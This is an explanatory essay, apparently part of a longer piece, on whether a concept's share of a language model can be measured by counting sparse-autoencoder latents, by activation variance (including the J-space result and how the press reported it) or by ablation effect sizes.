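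A wider dictionary probably does sometimes reveal finer distinctions that the model really makes, which is one defence of such a count. But minimising the combined error and penalty can also favour splits that correspond to nothing in the data. Shi and colleagues describe an experiment with data from two clusters of points, in which a dictionary of 1,000 latents with randomly constructed directions achieved a lower combined error and penalty than the best dictionary of two.

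Absorption is harder to notice. The word "short" always starts with S, so a token with the feature "short" also has the feature "starts with S". Suppose each feature has its own latent, the two latents have orthogonal unit directions, and both are active with strength 1. The penalty on this token is then 2λ. Training can lower it by adding the "starts with S" direction to the "short" latent and turning the "starts with S" latent off for this word. The reconstruction is still perfect, and the penalty falls to about 1.41λ because the combined direction has length √2.

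In a Gemma SAE, Chanin and colleagues found a latent that seemed to detect tokens starting with S but was inactive on "short". A latent for the word "short" was active instead, and its direction contained a small component of "starts with S". Turning that latent off made the model much less likely to name the correct first letter. When the researchers first removed only the S component, turning the latent off no longer had a significant effect, so the latent for "short" had been encoding the first letter in place of the general latent.

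The same could happen with motivation. A latent for wanting something might be inactive on the word "ambition" because the latent for "ambition" already includes the direction for wanting. Anyone counting motivation latents would then have to decide whether to include the "ambition" latent, and whether to count all of it.

Chanin and colleagues found absorption in every language-model SAE they tested, including hundreds of publicly available ones. It was more common in wider and sparser SAEs. Their measurements cover only first letters and depend on thresholds the researchers chose by inspecting the data. Absorption could be much more or less common for a concept like motivation.

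### Small dictionaries are incomplete and large ones combine concepts

One response is to look for a width at which the dictionary has one latent for each of the model's features. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025) tested whether such a width is likely to exist. They examined whether latents could be canonical units, which form a unique and complete list and don't break down further.

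A method called stitching tests whether a smaller SAE is complete by adding latents from a larger one. Adding latents close in direction to ones the smaller SAE already had usually made the reconstruction worse, because the SAE then represented the same information twice. Adding latents with no close counterpart tended to improve the reconstruction, which shows that the smaller SAEs had missed some information entirely.

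Larger dictionaries had a different defect, which Leask and colleagues illustrate with a network that represents three colours and three shapes. A small dictionary can have six latents, one for each colour and each shape, and a blue square then activates two of them. A dictionary with nine latents can have one for each combination, and a blue square then activates only one. This code is sparser, but it has no separate latent for blue.

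In the dictionary of six latents, three are about colour, so colour's share is 50%. In the dictionary of nine, every latent is about both colour and shape, so each concept's share is 100%.

The penalty encourages latents that combine concepts. For the token with the activation (4, 2), separate latents for French and questions have a total penalty of 5.66λ, while a single latent for French questions, pointing in the direction of (4, 2), has a penalty of 4.47λ.

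To look for combinations, the team trained an SAE, which they call a meta-SAE, on the latent directions of another SAE. It expressed the latent for Einstein as a sum that included "scientist", "Germany" and "famous person". According to Shi and colleagues, a meta-SAE with 2,304 latents captured about 55% of the variance in the 49,152 latent directions of a GPT-2 SAE, using about four of its own latents for each. They add that this analysis only breaks down the SAE's directions and doesn't test how the language model uses the pieces. The analysis does show that many latents can be broken down, which makes a count of them ambiguous.

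Leask and colleagues call the choice of dictionary size subjective and advise researchers to try several sizes and use whichever suits the task. They are uncertain whether canonical units exist.

### Changing only the random seed

SAEs of the same width can still learn different latents. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) trained pairs of SAEs on the same model with the same data in the same order, varying only the random starting weights. They then matched each latent in one SAE with a latent in the other to maximize the average similarity.

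A latent counted as shared if its encoder vector and its decoder direction both matched those of the same latent in the other SAE, with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 in each case. (A cosine similarity of 1 means two vectors point the same way, and 0 means they are at right angles.) Two SAEs with 32,768 latents, trained on the small model Pythia 160M, shared 42% of their latents. For SAEs of Llama 3 8B with about 131,000 latents, the figure was 30%. SAEs with more latents overlapped less. Across nine SAEs of Pythia, about 35% of the latents in a typical one had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

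Some SAEs are much more consistent. Paulo and Belrose found more overlap among SAEs trained with an activity penalty than among TopK SAEs. Shi and colleagues report that Leask and colleagues compared two SAEs with only 3,072 latents each and found counterparts for 94% of the latents, using a less demanding test that considered only decoder directions.

Two dictionaries trained from different seeds might share few latents and still both have 2% of their latents on motivation, just as two opinion polls can interview different people and get the same result. Labelling both dictionaries and comparing the counts would be a good test of whether the percentage is stable. But polls agree because they sample from a population that exists whether or not anyone conducts a poll, and it is unclear whether SAEs sample from a fixed population of features.

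Some evidence suggests that something stable underlies these differences. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 SAEs with different seeds on one layer of GPT-2. About 52% of the 16,384 latents in an SAE were stable, with a close counterpart in at least 95% of the other SAEs, and about 10% were unstable, with a counterpart in at most 5%. Removing stable latents damaged the reconstruction and the model's predictions far more than removing four times as many unstable ones. More training reduced the unstable fraction, but it levelled off at about 8%.

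The unstable latents of different SAEs also lay in much the same region, which had fewer effective dimensions than the region of the stable latents. Gerasimov and colleagues suggest that each SAE often learns a different set of axes for the same region. If they are right, the region is a property of the language model, but the number of latents an SAE has there depends partly on chance.

Counting only the stable latents would remove much of the dependence on the seed, but the count would still depend on the choice of autoencoder type and settings. Across the types and settings that Gerasimov and colleagues compared on this layer, the stable fraction ranged from 50% to 81%.

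### Dictionaries with nearly random directions

A percentage of latents describes the model only if the latents correspond to something the model has learned. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, first tested this on artificial data whose true features they knew. The data had 3,200 features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time and some active far more often than others. Four types of SAE, each with exactly 3,200 latents, explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7–9% of the features. The fourth, a TopK SAE, recovered 43%.

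When some features were more frequent than others, almost all the recovered features were among the most frequent. When every feature was equally frequent, the TopK SAE recovered 99.9% of them. Real models are closer to the uneven case, so a count would mostly miss any concept whose features are rare.

The team then turned to real activations from Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3 8B, where nobody has a list of correct features. They started each latent with a random direction and forced it to stay within a cosine similarity of 0.8 of that direction throughout training. If ordinary training finds the model's own features, these restricted SAEs should do much worse. They did nearly as well on several standard tests:

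| Test | Restricted SAE | Ordinary SAE |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting from a latent's description where it is active | 0.87 | 0.90 |
| Recognising a concept, such as a language, from one latent | 0.69 | 0.72 |
| Changing one fact about a subject without changing others | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Share of variance reconstructed | 0.79 | 0.85 |

Despite the restriction, these latents had some room to learn, because a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to its starting point can still have a similarity of 0.6 to a new direction at right angles to that starting point. When Korznikov and colleagues froze the directions completely, the share of variance fell to 0.58 and the score for changing facts fell to around 0.6. Shi and colleagues also mention an earlier study in which frozen directions did markedly worse at controlling one specific model behaviour. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results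 as a criticism of the tests, not a verdict against SAEs.

The description score matters most for a count of latents, because the count relies on labels. Gerasimov and colleagues trained SAEs on a GPT-2 whose weights were still random. The latents were mostly unstable from seed to seed, but some of their descriptions still scored highly. An investigator who relied on labels alone might therefore find latents "about motivation" in an untrained network.

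### What the dictionary leaves out

The latents don't add up to the whole activation. The SAEs for Claude 3 Sonnet explained at least 65% of the variance in the activations, which leaves up to 35% that no latent accounts for. Using the number of latents as the denominator leaves out this remainder.

Templeton and colleagues also found latents for only about 60% of London's boroughs, even in their largest dictionary, though Claude could list them all. The model may represent some of the others through combinations of broader latents, just as "large non-capital city" and "in New York state" together pick out New York City.

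Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024), in *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, studied the unexplained part. For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, they fitted a curve to the unexplained fraction of the variance at different dictionary widths. Shi and colleagues give it as

0.186 + 2.708 × n^(−0.317)

where n is the number of latents. The formula gives 31% for 16,384 latents and 22% for about a million. If the trend continued, no dictionary of this type would ever get below 18.6%.

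The remainder, or error, is partly systematic. Engels and colleagues could predict about half of it from the activation with a linear formula, and larger SAEs mostly had high error on the same tokens as smaller ones. When the researchers replaced the activation with the SAE's reconstruction, both the linearly predictable part of the error and the rest made the model's predictions worse, each in proportion to its size. Some of the error may consist of features that the SAE hasn't learned, and some may be structure that no short sum of directions can capture.

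The variance that an SAE leaves unexplained may have a different mix of concepts from the dictionary. Suppose an SAE explains 65% of the variance, and motivation accounts for 2% of the explained part. Motivation's share of the total variance could be as low as 1.3%, if none of the unexplained part concerns motivation, or as high as 36.3%, if all of it does.

### A budget instead of a count

Counting also gives every latent the same weight, however little it affects the model's output. Shi and colleagues mention an SAE that used 593 latents for a single direction in a model's activations, although changing that direction had almost no effect on the output after the first token. Another SAE, trained to preserve the model's output, used two latents for the same direction.

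Bereska, Tzifa-Kratira and colleagues (2025), in *Superposition as Lossy Compression*, offer a much better basis for a share. They run the SAE on a large sample of tokens, add up each latent's strength over the sample, and divide by the total for all latents:

p_i = Σ_s z_{i,s} / Σ_j Σ_s z_{j,s}

Here z_{i,s} is the strength of latent i on token s. They call p_i the latent's share of the representational budget. Their reasoning is that the penalty limits total activity, so a latent can be strongly active only if this improves the reconstruction enough.

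They then use entropy, a measure of how evenly the budget is spread, to calculate an effective number of features for the whole layer:

F = exp(−Σ p_i ln p_i)

If four latents each have 25% of the budget, F is 4. If one has 70% and the other three have 10% each, F is about 2.6, because the weaker latents contribute less. A dead latent has no budget, so it adds nothing to F.

Bereska and colleagues use these budgets to compare layers and networks, but one could also add up the budgets of all the latents about motivation to give that concept a share. It would be a share of a definite resource, summed activation, and the budgets of all latents would add up to 100%. The share would depend on the sample of texts, which the investigator can state.

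A share based on summed activation would also be unaffected by the simplest kind of splitting, where two latents that are never active together replace one, each active on half of the original's tokens at the same strength as before. The count for the concept doubles, but its summed activation and its share of the budget stay the same.

The team tested the effective number of features on 100 toy models that compressed 20 features into five neurons. Their SAE estimates had a correlation of 0.94 with reference values calculated directly from the models' weights. This is strong evidence that SAE activations can track how many features a small network represents, but the experiment didn't test whether the budget of any particular feature is correct.

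One experiment varied the dictionary width of sparse autoencoders (SAEs) applied to networks with 64 hidden neurons, which were trained to tell whether a group of bits had an odd or even number of ones. With a sparsity penalty of 0.1 or more, the effective number of features levelled off as the dictionary grew, though a penalty of 10 suppressed the features entirely. With a weak penalty of 0.01, the number kept growing because the SAE kept splitting features into smaller pieces. The plateau is probably the best evidence that an SAE measurement can reflect the network more than the dictionary. However, it comes from small networks with a known number of meaningful features, and a researcher studying a chatbot has no such number to check against.

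Bereska and colleagues report that about 21,000 latents were active at some point in one feed-forward layer of Pythia-70M, but that the effective number of features was 5,600. Elsewhere in the paper, they give about 10,000 for the same layer. They accept that absolute counts vary with the SAE, but argue that comparisons are still valid if the researcher analyses every network with the same setup.

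A researcher could apply the same sparse-autoencoder setup to a model before and after extra training on novels and find that the share of features assigned to motivation had risen from 2% to 3%. That could be a useful result about the effect of the novels, even if another setup would have given 5% and 7%.

Shares are still ambiguous when a latent can represent a combination of concepts. If French and questions have separate latents, the activation (4, 2) has strengths of 4.24 for French and 1.41 for questions, measured along directions of length one, so French gets 75% of the budget on this token and questions get 25%. If a single latent represents French questions, it gets the whole budget, and dividing that between the two concepts would require another rule.

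The penalty on activity is part of the SAE's training, and the language model's training normally has no such penalty. A latent's budget therefore measures how much of the SAE's limited activity is used to describe a direction, which may differ from how much capacity the language model uses to represent it.

### Four ways to weight the same latents

Summed activation is only one of several reasonable weights. In an invented example, a dictionary has 1,000 live latents, each with a direction of length one, and everyone agrees that 50 of them are about motivation. On a mixed collection of texts, each motivation latent is active on 1% of tokens, always with strength 10, and each of the other 950 is active on 4%, always with strength 2. The table also shows a collection of job applications, on which each motivation latent is active on 5% of tokens and nothing else changes.

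| Weight given to each latent | Motivation's share, mixed texts | Motivation's share, job applications |
|---|---|---|
| One per latent | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| How often it is active | 1.3% | 6.2% |
| Summed activation | 6.2% | 24.8% |
| Variance of its activation | 25.3% | 61.9% |

On the mixed texts, for example, the motivation latents have a summed activation of 50 × 0.01 × 10 = 5 per token and the others have 950 × 0.04 × 2 = 76, so motivation's share is 5/81, or 6.2%. Each latent's variance here is p(1 − p)a², where p is the fraction of tokens on which it is active and a is its strength when active. Variance gives motivation a much higher share because it depends on the square of the strength, and the motivation latents are rarely active but strong when they are.

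Each of the eight percentages is a correct answer to a precise question. The count measures how many entries the dictionary has for motivation, and the second weight measures how often the SAE uses them. Summed activation is the budget of Bereska and colleagues. Variance is the closest of the four to what the SAE's reconstruction error measures. Someone who says only that motivation takes up some percentage of the model's features could mean any of the eight, and on the mixed texts the largest is nearly 20 times the smallest.

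### Who decides which latents are about motivation

The example assumed that everyone agreed on the 50 latents. In practice, researchers label latents from the texts that activate them most strongly, and they usually have a language model write the descriptions because no person could label millions of latents by hand.

People easily find patterns in the sentences that score highest along a direction in a model's activations, even when the direction is random. Shi and colleagues describe a 2021 study of BERT, an older language model, in which annotators found a pattern in the top-scoring sentences for 80% of the coordinates of the model's activations and 82% of random directions. They found one in only 14% of randomly chosen sets of sentences. The top-scoring sentences do have something in common, but that doesn't show that the model uses the direction.

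Even a low false-positive rate can greatly inflate the count when a concept is rare. Suppose 1,000 of a million latents (0.1%) are about motivation, and a labeller finds 90% of them but also wrongly includes 1% of the others. The list then has 900 correct entries and 9,990 wrong ones, so the reported share is 1.1%, about eleven times the true share.

Better labelling would reduce such errors, but someone still has to decide what the concept includes. When Templeton and colleagues checked which concepts had their own latents, a person judged whether each description was specific enough. For the physicist Richard Feynman, the description "mid-20th century physicists such as Richard Feynman" was too general, but one that said "especially Richard Feynman" was barely specific enough.

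The concept of motivation has much vaguer boundaries than the concept of Feynman. One latent in Claude 3 Sonnet is active when someone says they want to be alone. Another concerns inner conflict, and nearby latents include ones for reluctance, guilt, weighing trade-offs and conflicts between legal principles. A psychologist might count the desire to be alone, reluctance and guilt as motives, while a manager studying staff motivation might count none of them.

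## What a share of activation variance means

Total activation variance depends only on the model, the layer and the texts, whereas a count of latents depends on a dictionary that researchers train and label. In July 2026, newspapers reported a percentage of total activation variance for one part of Claude's activations.

### How variance adds up

An investigator runs a model on a collection of texts, records the activation h at one layer for every token, and calculates the average activation μ. The activation variance is the average squared distance between them:

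V = average of |h − μ|²

This equals the sum of the variances of the separate coordinates. Rotating the axes leaves it unchanged, because a rotation doesn't change distances.

To find the fraction that a set of directions explains, the investigator replaces each h with ĥ, the nearest point to it that μ plus multiples of those directions can reach:

fraction explained = 1 − (average of |h − ĥ|²) / V

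If the activations have a variance of 9 along one axis and 1 along another, the first axis explains 90%.

When an activation is a sum of feature strengths times directions, its variance is

V = Σ_i Var(f_i) |w_i|² + Σ_{i≠j} Cov(f_i, f_j) (w_i · w_j)

Cov stands for covariance, which is positive when two strengths tend to rise together and negative when one tends to rise as the other falls. The first sum has a term for each feature, and the second has cross terms for pairs of features. A cross term is zero if the two directions are at right angles or the two strengths are uncorrelated. If all the cross terms are zero, the features' shares add up to 100%.

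Variance avoids two problems with feature capacity. Doubling the length of a direction and halving the feature's strength leaves Var(f)|w|² the same, so the choice of units doesn't matter. Splitting a concept doesn't have to matter either. Take the earlier example of motivation along (1, 0), which someone replaces with wanting money and wanting praise at 30 degrees to either side. If motivation had a variance of 1, the two new features have variances of 1/3 each and always rise together, so they contribute

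1/3 + 1/3 + 2 × 1/3 × 1/2 = 1

Motivation keeps its variance of 1 as long as the cross terms between its own parts count towards it.

The cross terms between different concepts are harder to assign. Suppose a layer represents only motivation and sport, with directions of length one that overlap by 0.5. Each strength has a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.5, perhaps because many sports reports describe what drives the athletes. The total is

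V = 1 + 1 + 2 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 2.5

Each feature's own term is 40% of this. The other 20% belongs to neither feature alone, and there are several reasonable ways to deal with it:

| Rule | Motivation | Sport | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Count only each feature's own term | 40% | 40% | 80% |
| Split the cross terms equally | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Ask what each direction explains by itself | 70% | 70% | 140% |
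| Credit motivation's direction first, then what sport's adds | 70% | 30% | 100% |
| Credit sport's direction first, then what motivation's adds | 30% | 70% | 100% |

The 70% includes variance along motivation's direction that is partly due to sport. The variance along that direction is 1 + 0.25 + 0.5 = 1.75, which is 70% of 2.5. If the correlation were −0.5 instead, the cross terms would be negative and the total variance would be 1.5, so the two features' own terms would add up to 133% of it.

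A standard way to eliminate cross terms is to choose directions that are at right angles and along which the activations are uncorrelated. These are called principal components, and their shares of the variance add up to 100%. In this example, one component points halfway between motivation and sport and has 90% of the variance. The other points along the difference between them and has 10%. Both percentages are well defined, but each describes a combination of motivation and sport rather than either concept alone.

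Variance also leaves out anything constant. If a model represented motivation with the same strength on every token, that activity would be part of μ and add nothing to V, so its share of the variance would be zero.

"Explained variance" can also mean the share of the variance in a feature's strength that a readout recovers from the activation. Shi and colleagues define a score that measures this share. A readout might score 100% by recovering motivation's strength perfectly, even if motivation accounted for only 0.1% of the activation's variance.

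Because variance depends on squares, a few very large coordinates can dominate the total. Suppose a layer has 768 uncorrelated coordinates, of which 767 have a variance of 1 and one has a variance of 1,000. That one coordinate accounts for 57% of the total. Whitening the activations, or rescaling them so that the variance is equal in every direction, prevents this and reduces the coordinate's share to 0.13%. Anyone reporting a variance share therefore needs to specify whether the activations were whitened, as well as the layer, the texts and the rule for cross terms.

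### The Jacobian lens and the J-space

Anthropic's paper *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives an unusually well-documented figure for the J-space's share of activation variance. The J-space is the set of activations that can be built from a small number of token directions, which the researchers found with a method they call the Jacobian lens.

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. If raising one coordinate of the residual stream by 0.01 in a middle layer raises a coordinate near the end of the model by 0.03, the corresponding entry is 3. For each layer, the researchers calculated how every coordinate at one token position affects every coordinate near the end of the model, at that position and all later positions. They averaged the tables over positions and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. Multiplying the averaged table by the model's output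 matrix gives one direction for each token in the vocabulary.

The dot product of an activation with the direction for "spider" estimates how strongly that activation pushes the model toward saying "spider", now or later. The averaging keeps effects that are similar across contexts. If a change made "spider" more likely in half the prompts and less likely by the same amount in the other half, the average effect would be zero.

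When Claude Sonnet 4.5 read "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens showed "spider" in the middle layers, although the word appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. The researchers swapped the activation's components along the "spider" and "ant" directions, and the answer changed from 8 to 6. *J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the Hugging Face website, reports a similar readout from Gemma 3 4B, a much smaller open model, where "spiders" was the top word in layers 22 to 24 of 34.

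The token directions typically span the whole residual stream, so with no limit on how many are used, they could reconstruct every activation perfectly and the J-space would explain 100% of the variance. The researchers therefore allow only k directions at a time, all with positive weights. This limit is somewhat arbitrary and varies between experiments, but is usually 25 or below.

For the variance measurement, the researchers chose k by adding token directions to the reconstruction of an activation until the next one improved it less than a direction from an equally large random set would. In the layers between about 38% and 92% of the way through the model, which they call the workspace, the median k was around 25.

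They then calculated how much of the variance the token directions explained at that median number and subtracted what random directions explained. The difference never exceeded 10% in the five workspace layers they measured.

Subtracting the share explained by random directions makes the test fairer, because any large set of directions will contain some that happen to fit. In a space as wide as GPT-2 small's, the best match among 50,257 random directions typically explains a little over 2% of a vector's squared length, and 25 of them together explain far more. But after the subtraction, the percentage no longer measures the full share that the token directions explain. If the token directions explained 17% of the variance and the random ones explained 9%, the published figure would be 8%, even though 83% of the variance, rather than 92%, would lie outside the J-space.

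The same paper gives several other figures that someone could describe as the J-space's share of the model:

| What the paper divides | What counts as J-space | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Variance of the residual stream in five layers | About 25 token directions, minus what random directions explain | At most 10% |
| Squared length of a vector for a concept | The best combination of 16 token directions | 6–7% (median) |
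| Squared length of a vector for an unspoken step in reasoning | The best combination of 25 token directions | Roughly 10–15% |
| Latents in a sparse autoencoder | Latents that point mainly towards a few tokens, apart from those that directly produce the next token | Up to about 15% |
| Dimensions of the residual stream | All token directions together | Typically 100% |

An extension of the lens, trained to describe activations with whole phrases, explained 31% of the variance after whitening on the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5. That figure isn't comparable with the 10%, because the model and the total both differ. But the basic lens does miss some content that the model could put into words. It has no direction for a word that the tokenizer splits into pieces, so "blackmail" shows up only as "black".

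An investigator could use the lens to look for motivation by measuring the variance along the direction for the token "motivation". But the directions for "motivation", "drive" and "desire" probably overlap, and their strengths probably rise together. When the researchers told Claude to concentrate on citrus fruits, for instance, "orange" and sometimes "lemon" appeared among the top words. The investigator would have to decide which words count as motivation and how to handle the cross terms between those words and the rest.

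### Variance and influence

The 6–7% figure comes from an experiment on whether the J-space matters more than its size suggests. To get a vector for a concept, the researchers asked Claude to "Tell me about" it, recorded the activation just before the response, and subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The percentage is a share of that vector's squared length, not of variation across a collection of texts. The J-space part of the vector and the remainder are at right angles, so their squared lengths add up to the total.

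In the swap test described earlier, exchanging the J-space parts succeeded in 59% of trials and exchanging the remainders in 5%. Using the token directions themselves raised the success rate to 88%. These are success rates for separate interventions, so they aren't shares of the model's behaviour and needn't add up to 100%.

The researchers rescaled both parts to the same length before the swaps. At its natural size, the J-space part is about a quarter as long as the whole vector, since the square root of 0.065 is about 0.25. The comparison therefore shows that a change inside the J-space affects the answer far more than a change of the same size outside it. It doesn't show how much each part contributes at its natural strength.

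The researchers swapped the remainders again while holding the relevant J-space components at their original values, and the 5% fell to zero. So even the remainder's small effect had passed through the J-space in later layers.

The lens looks for directions that make Claude say particular words, so it's hardly surprising that those directions affect which word Claude says. The researchers therefore ran a similar test on unspoken steps in reasoning, such as the spider in the question about legs. They built a vector for each step without using the lens, from prompts that implied the step in different ways. Swapping the J-space parts of these vectors changed the answer to the expected one in 61% of 90 prompts. Swapping the remainders did so in 28%, which fell to 6% when the researchers held the J-space components in place. This is stronger evidence that a small part of the variance can have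 most of the influence on an answer.

The influence depends on the task, however. In another experiment, the researchers gave Claude a passage in Spanish and swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the J-space. Claude then identified the language as French and named Victor Hugo as a famous author in that language, but it still continued the passage in fluent Spanish when asked. The representation outside the J-space was evidently enough for continuing the text.

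Variance and influence can differ because later parts of the network amplify some directions more than others. One measure of this amplification is how strongly the next feed-forward block responds to a direction, scaled so that random directions score 1. In the workspace layers, token directions reached about 10, while the directions that individual neurons write to stayed near 1.

Suppose 6% of the activation variance lies along directions where a block's output changes by 10 units per unit of input, and the other 94% lies along directions where it changes by 1. Output variance depends on the square of that response, so the two parts contribute in the ratio 600 to 94. If the block handles them separately and the results are uncorrelated, the 6% accounts for 86% of the variance in what the block adds to the residual stream. This calculation is only an illustration, because a real block is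 nonlinear and its response to one direction depends on what else is active.

In *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026) explain mathematically which directions score highly under the lens. They call these directions coherent features and compare them to leading Lyapunov modes, the patterns of disturbance that grow most as a dynamical system runs. On this account, a direction's score depends on what happens to a small change along it, and can be high even if the direction has little variance. When Ostrow and colleagues varied the features' coherence in simple tasks, the lens's response changed as they had predicted. They take no position on whether such features form a workspace.

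Conversely, a direction might have a large variance that later layers mostly ignore, or a large effect that differs so much between contexts that the lens averages it away. Even if someone established that motivation accounted for 30% of the variance in a layer, we still wouldn't know how much motivation affects what the model writes.

### "Under a tenth" in the paper and in the news

In the workspace layers tested, about 25 token directions at a time explain at most 10 percentage points more of the residual stream's variance than random directions do. This measurement doesn't give a share of the model's parameters, neurons, arithmetic or stored information, and it doesn't cover the first third of the layers, where the lens produces almost nothing readable.

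The paper describes the result in two ways. The section on the J-space's capacity describes the 10% as an excess over the random directions. The methods section omits the comparison and gives 10% as the J-space's maximum share of "total activation variance". Someone who reads only the methods section could reasonably conclude that at least 90% of the variance lies outside the J-space, which doesn't follow if the 10% is an excess.

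*A global workspace in language models* (2026), Anthropic's summary for general readers, omits the word "variance" and puts the J-space at "less than a tenth of the overall activity in Claude's internal processing". A reader could take "activity" to mean calculations, active neurons or thoughts. "Overall" also suggests a total for the whole model, but the researchers measured one vector per token position in five layers. Elsewhere in the summary, Anthropic describes J-space patterns as smaller in magnitude than other representations, which is closer to the actual measurement.

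Following the summary, Au's column *Inside AI's mind* in the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard calls the J-space a small thinking room with "less than 10 percent of all the activity". The column also places it in "roughly layers 38 to 92 in Claude", but those numbers are percentages of the model's depth. The researchers numbered the layers from 0 to 100 and don't reveal how many Claude has.

The Axios article *Anthropic says Claude has carved out its own space to ponder* gives no percentage. It contrasts a small workspace with a "far larger volume of automatic computation", much as the paper's introduction does. This avoids a misleading number, but "volume of computation" still sounds like an amount of arithmetic, which the experiment didn't measure.

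*J-Space* describes the result most accurately. It puts the share of activation variance at about 10% beyond the random-direction control, limits that figure to the layers measured, and warns that it is neither a share of the model's dimensions nor an amount of information.

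## Whether ablation effect sizes can give a share

Ablation measures how much a concept affects what a model writes more directly than variance does. A researcher removes or overwrites part of the model's computation, runs the model again and records how much worse it does. If the model did 30% worse without the concept of motivation, someone could reasonably propose that motivation's share of its performance is 30%.

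Measuring ablation effects has an advantage over counting, because a change in the output shows that the model was using whatever the investigator removed. Neither a label on a latent nor a share of variance shows this. Shi and colleagues rank claims about features by strength, and claims near the top of their scale require intervening on the model and measuring how its behaviour changes.

An investigator has to find a concept before removing it. If motivation has a direction d of length one, subtracting (d · h)d from each activation h deletes motivation, but also deletes part of every other feature whose direction overlaps with d. With an overlap of 0.5, as between motivation and sport in the earlier variance example, sport's direction loses a quarter of its squared length. Even if the investigator has found exactly the right parts of the model, the size of the effect still depends on what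 replaces them.

### What replaces the removed part

Every ablation replaces a component's output with something else, because later layers still require an input. Zero ablation replaces the output with zeros. Mean ablation uses the component's average output over a collection of texts, and resample ablation uses its output on another text chosen at random.

Suppose a component outputs 4 on half of all texts and 6 on the other half, and the model's error is the squared difference between that output and the number later layers receive. Zero ablation replaces the output with 0, so the average error is (16 + 36)/2 = 26. Mean ablation replaces it with 5, so the error is always 1. Resample ablation replaces it with the output from a randomly chosen text, which is right half the time and off by 2 otherwise, so the average error is 2. The output only carries information about which of the two kinds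 of text the input is. All three methods remove that information, but the largest effect is 26 times the smallest.

Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, attribute such gaps to two kinds of damage. Deletion is the loss of information about the current text. Spoofing is the harm done by the replacement value, which may make later layers treat the text as a different one or put them in a state that never occurred in training. To minimize spoofing, they choose the constant that keeps the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the original ones, a method they call optimal ablation. In the example, the best constant is the mean, but in a real network it usually has to be found by training.

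Li and Janson compared the methods on GPT-2 small, using a task called indirect object identification. Given "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". They ablated each attention head and feed-forward block in turn. For the median component, the effect under optimal ablation was 11.1% of the effect under zero ablation, 17.7% of that under resample ablation and 33.0% of that under mean ablation. Zero ablation therefore typically makes a component look about nine times as important as optimal ablation does.

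There is a good case for treating optimal ablation as the standard. Li and Janson prove that no other replacement that ignores the current text can do less damage, so any extra damage another one does must come from the replacement itself. This removes one arbitrary choice, but the best constant still depends on the texts and on the measure of error. The method also measures what the model could do without a component, which isn't the same as how much the component does.

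The choice between zero and mean ablation also affects how much of a model seems necessary for a task. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) reports that a model has to keep more components to maintain performance when the rest are set to zero than when they are set to their means.

Zero ablation can even strengthen the signal that it is supposed to remove. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, studied neurons that help a model judge whether a statement is true. They measured each replacement on a scale where +1 is the neuron's normal value for a statement, −1 is its value for a matching statement with the opposite truth value, and 0 is the midpoint:

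dose = 2(m − v)/Δ

Here v is the replacement, m is the midpoint of the two values, and Δ is the opposite statement's value minus the original one's. Suppose a neuron's activation is 3 on a true statement and 1 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of 2 × (2 − 0)/(−2) = −2, so the neuron now signals "false" more strongly than it does for the false statement. Setting it to zero on the false statement gives a dose of +2, which doubles the original signal. Mean ablation gives a dose close to 0 on average, but not for every pair of statements. In all three standard methods, the data determine the dose, so the experimenter doesn't choose it.

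### When effects don't add up

Even with an agreed replacement, the effects of removing different parts of a model may not add up to the effect of removing them together. Suppose a story mentions a runner who hopes to win a race, and the model has to complete "She trained every morning because she wanted to". One part of the model represents her motive, and another copies phrases from earlier in the story. If either part is enough to produce "win", removing only one has no effect. The two separate effects then add up to 0%, although removing both parts has a 100% effect.

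Now suppose the model needs both parts, perhaps because one represents that she has a goal and the other represents which sport she does. Removing either part causes a 100% drop, so the effects add up to 200%.

The interaction is the joint effect minus the sum of the separate effects. It is 100 percentage points in the first case and −100 in the second. When it is zero, removal effects work as shares. If one part always supplies 60 correct answers out of 100 and the other always supplies the remaining 40, the effects are 60% and 40%, and no further rule is needed. The proposal would therefore be good if the parts of language models mostly worked independently.

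### Self-repair

In many experiments, ablation effect sizes don't give a share. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (*The Hydra Effect*, 2023) studied a language model with 7 billion parameters on 1,209 factual prompts, such as which sport a person plays. For each layer, they calculated the direct effect, which is how much the layer's own output adds to the score of the model's preferred answer. They then replaced that output with the same layer's output from other prompts and measured how far the answer's final score fell.

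The score fell much less than expected from the direct effects. In one example, replacing the output of attention layer 18 made attention layer 20 contribute more. Some late feed-forward blocks, which normally lower the score of the preferred answer, also lowered it less. For ablations in the middle layers, these changes made up for about 70% of the loss, so ablating a layer that directly added 10 points to the score would lower it by only about 3.

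Researchers call this self-repair. An earlier suggestion was that models learn it from dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but this model was trained without dropout.

*Conditional Co-Ablation* (Gong, Lu and colleagues, 2026) gives a clear example from GPT-2 small. Three attention heads are largely responsible for writing "Mary" in the sentence about the store. The model normally scores the right name 2.57 points above the wrong one, and removing all three heads changes this margin by only 0.28, or 11%. Eight other heads act as backups. Removing them along with the three main heads does 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of the individual effects.

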